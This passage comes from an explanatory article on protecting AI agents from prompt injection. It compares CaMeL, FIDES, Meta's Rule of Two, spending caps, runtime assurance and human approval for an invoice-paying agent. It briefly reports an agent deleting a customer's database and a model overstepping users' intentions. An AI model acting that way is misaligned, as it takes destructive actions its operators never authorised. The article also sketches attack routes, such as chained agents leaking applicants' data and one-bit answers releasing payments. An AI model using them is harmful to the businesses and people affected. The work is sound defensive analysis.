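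The danger grows with the number of branches. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

Connecting several protected agents creates another weakness. Suppose one CaMeL agent reads the invoices and a second makes the payments. If the first includes text from an invoice in its message to the second, the second treats that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used this weakness in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* to make a group of CaMeL agents email job applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent followed its own rules.

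Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. Across five models, the average attack success rate on their benchmark was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. How engineers connect the agents also affects usefulness. In simulations without language models, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that certain features of the network were closely related to the number of tool calls involving sensitive data, the calls to which restrictions apply.

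### Labels without a fixed plan

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the agent choose its next step as it goes. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables and lets the agent see everything else.

Its label for a combined text marks the text as untrusted if any part is untrusted, and as readable only by people allowed to read every part. If the finance and legal departments may read a contract, and finance and the supplier may read an invoice, only finance may read a report that quotes both. One policy allows a consequential call only if the call's label is trusted, and another allows information to leave only if every recipient is an authorised reader.

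FIDES can also let a small amount of untrusted information through. For example, a quarantined model might answer only yes or no when asked whether an invoice is for paper, and a policy can allow the agent to act on that answer. An attacker then controls one bit, but the harm depends on what the agent does with it. If "yes" releases a $5,000 payment, an attacker can trigger the payment by getting the model to answer "yes."

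With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. It completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent with its policy checks off. When both agents ran with the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, because the basic agent lost access to important tools as soon as it read anything untrusted. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the order of its actions. It also depends on someone remembering to label untrusted data, because the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

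### Meta's Rule of Two

Most companies won't build an interpreter that tracks labels. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

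The invoice agent has all three, so it shouldn't work alone. The company could remove A by accepting invoices only from verified suppliers through a secure website, though one of those suppliers might still be dishonest or lose control of its account. It could remove C by having the agent only prepare payments, which a person then releases. The agent couldn't do the job without B, its access to the company's money.

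The rule is meant to prevent the most serious results of prompt injection. Meta states that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, Replit's agent deleted a customer's database with no attacker involved, and it might have complied with the rule.

### Limits on permissions, money and time

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to create payments to existing suppliers, but not to read contracts, add suppliers or change their bank details. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised. For example, a company that lends the agent an accountant's login lets it do everything the accountant can do with that login.

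Software such as Progent can check these limits at every call. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open-weight model, it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, possibly because the changes also made the attack less convincing to the agent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers work for a company that builds similar defences, and they tried only one adaptive attack. They acknowledge that researchers have tested most systems of this kind only on fixed attacks, the practice that made many earlier defences look stronger than they were.

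Isolation limits what the agent's software can reach. If the agent opens attachments in a sandbox with no route to the rest of the network, a malicious file can't spread from there. This works only if the isolation is complete, and OpenAI's sandboxes were not fully isolated before the Hugging Face break-in.

Caps and delays limit the loss even when every other protection fails. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, recommends limits on both the rate of actions and their cumulative cost. Suppose the company allows the agent to spend at most D dollars a day, holds each payment for h days and cancels pending payments once someone notices a problem. If that takes t days, the largest possible loss is

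D × (t − h), or zero if h is at least t

If the daily cap is $30,000 and a problem goes unnoticed for three days, the company could lose $90,000 without a delay and $30,000 with a two-day delay. A three-day delay would prevent any loss. Many invoices allow 30 days for payment, so the delay would cost very little.

This calculation doesn't depend on the model's failure rate, but it does require that the agent can't change the limits or cancel the delay, and that someone compares the payments with independent records. An attacker can still stay below the cap for months if nobody notices, or use it up with false invoices so that genuine suppliers have to wait.

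### Overriding a complex controller with a simple one

Control engineers use a related method called runtime assurance. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described one version, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system because it performs better, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover it.

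Suppose a complex program controls the water flowing into a tank 10 metres high. The level can rise by at most 0.2 metres a minute, the monitor reads it once a minute, and the inlet valve takes three minutes to close. The monitor must then start closing the valve by the time it reads

10 − 0.2 × (1 + 3) = 9.2 metres

If the sensor and valve work and the complex program can't interfere with them, the tank won't overflow whatever the program does, even if it is a language model under an attacker's control. For more complicated machines, engineers look for a function V(x) of the system's state x that always decreases while the simple controller is running. If every state with V(x) ≤ 1 is safe, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller before V(x) exceeds 1.

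The method works only if sensors can measure the danger in time and a simple controller can keep the system safe. Stopping is enough to keep the water tank safe, but an aeroplane's simple controller has to keep it flying. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a simpler backup based on the older 747's.

Paying invoices partly fits these requirements. Holding a payment is usually a safe fallback, and simple software can measure how much money has left the account. But no instrument can measure whether a supplier repaired the roof. The method suits language models even less when they write advice or news, because a simple program can't recognise most harmful statements.

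### Human approval

A person can catch mistakes that no fixed rule covers. An accountant may know, for example, that the roof repair never took place, or that a supplier never bills twice in one month. But the accountant can only judge what is on the screen. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, an agent that has been misled will pass its mistake on to the accountant. The approval request should therefore show the original invoice and the company's own records.

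People often approve requests out of habit. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's, which suggests a warning's design matters. In hospitals, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests.

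Most of the requests and warnings were probably about harmless actions, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But seeing mostly harmless requests makes it harder to stay alert. If the invoice agent asks for approval 200 times a week and one request in 10,000 is bad, the accountant will see about one bad request a year. If the agent asked only about large payments and new bank details, each request would deserve more attention. An attacker who learns the threshold can bill just below it, so the smaller payments still need a cap on their total.

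OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to follow its confirmation policy for high-risk actions during computer use, and lets developers add their own rules. The policy is part of the model's instructions, so it is easy to update. But the model has to recognise when an action requires confirmation, so this safeguard can fail in the same way as other trained behaviour. By contrast, if payment software requires an accountant's approval before it makes a payment, the agent can't skip that step.

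In Meta's example of a travel assistant, a person must confirm any action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. Meta also warns that some jobs run in the background, where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

### The designs compared

| Design | Guarantee | Main assumption | Cost in usefulness | Remaining risk for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formats, lists and value limits | Outputs have a permitted form | Correct records and limits | Unusual invoices need a person | A wrong payment in the right form |
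| Two-model pattern | Untrusted text can't add an action to the plan | Trusted request | Less freedom to adapt | False amounts, steering between branches |
| CaMeL | As above, and every call obeys a policy | Trusted request and tools, correct labels and policies | 77% of AgentDojo tasks against 84%, far fewer in some later tests | False invoices, misleading text |
| FIDES | Labelled data goes only where policy allows | Correct labels and policies | 6.3% fewer tasks even with policy checks off | False invoices, leaks through the order of actions |
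| Rule of Two | No unsupervised agent has all three properties | Correct classification of inputs and access | Loss of one ability, or supervision | The agent's own mistakes |
| Permissions, caps and delays | A maximum loss | The agent can't change the limits, and someone notices errors | Large or urgent payments wait | Losses below the cap |
| Runtime assurance | The system stays within safe limits | Measurable danger and a working fallback | Some needless interventions | Fraud that no sensor can measure |
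| Human approval | No payment without a person's consent | An alert, well-informed person | Staff time and delay | Routine approval of a bad payment |

### Whether better models make restrictions unnecessary

If models are learning to resist attacks, the security CaMeL adds may not justify the loss of useful work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, without CaMeL, none of 949 attacks in their benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 36.1% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. In a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. In these tests, a company using GPT-5.5 would have lost useful work without any measured gain in security.

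The main objection is that these attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the choice of attacks, and that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. For example, Gray Swan's injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 about a fifth of the time within 15 attempts. An attacker could easily make that many attempts on an invoice agent by sending it 15 emails.

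Resistance to injection doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes either, as GPT-5.6's tendency to overstep users' intentions shows.

The restrictions may also reduce performance less as models improve. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, CaMeL reduced performance on the professional tasks by 13.4 percentage points instead of 21.6. These models are probably better at writing a complete plan before they see the data.

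The case for dropping a restriction depends on how much useful work it prevents. A company with a very resistant model might give up CaMeL for an agent that only sorts invoices, because CaMeL's separation prevents some useful work and sorting errors are easy to correct. The company would have much less reason to remove a daily spending cap from an agent that pays invoices, because the cap rarely interferes with legitimate work and limits the loss from any kind of error.
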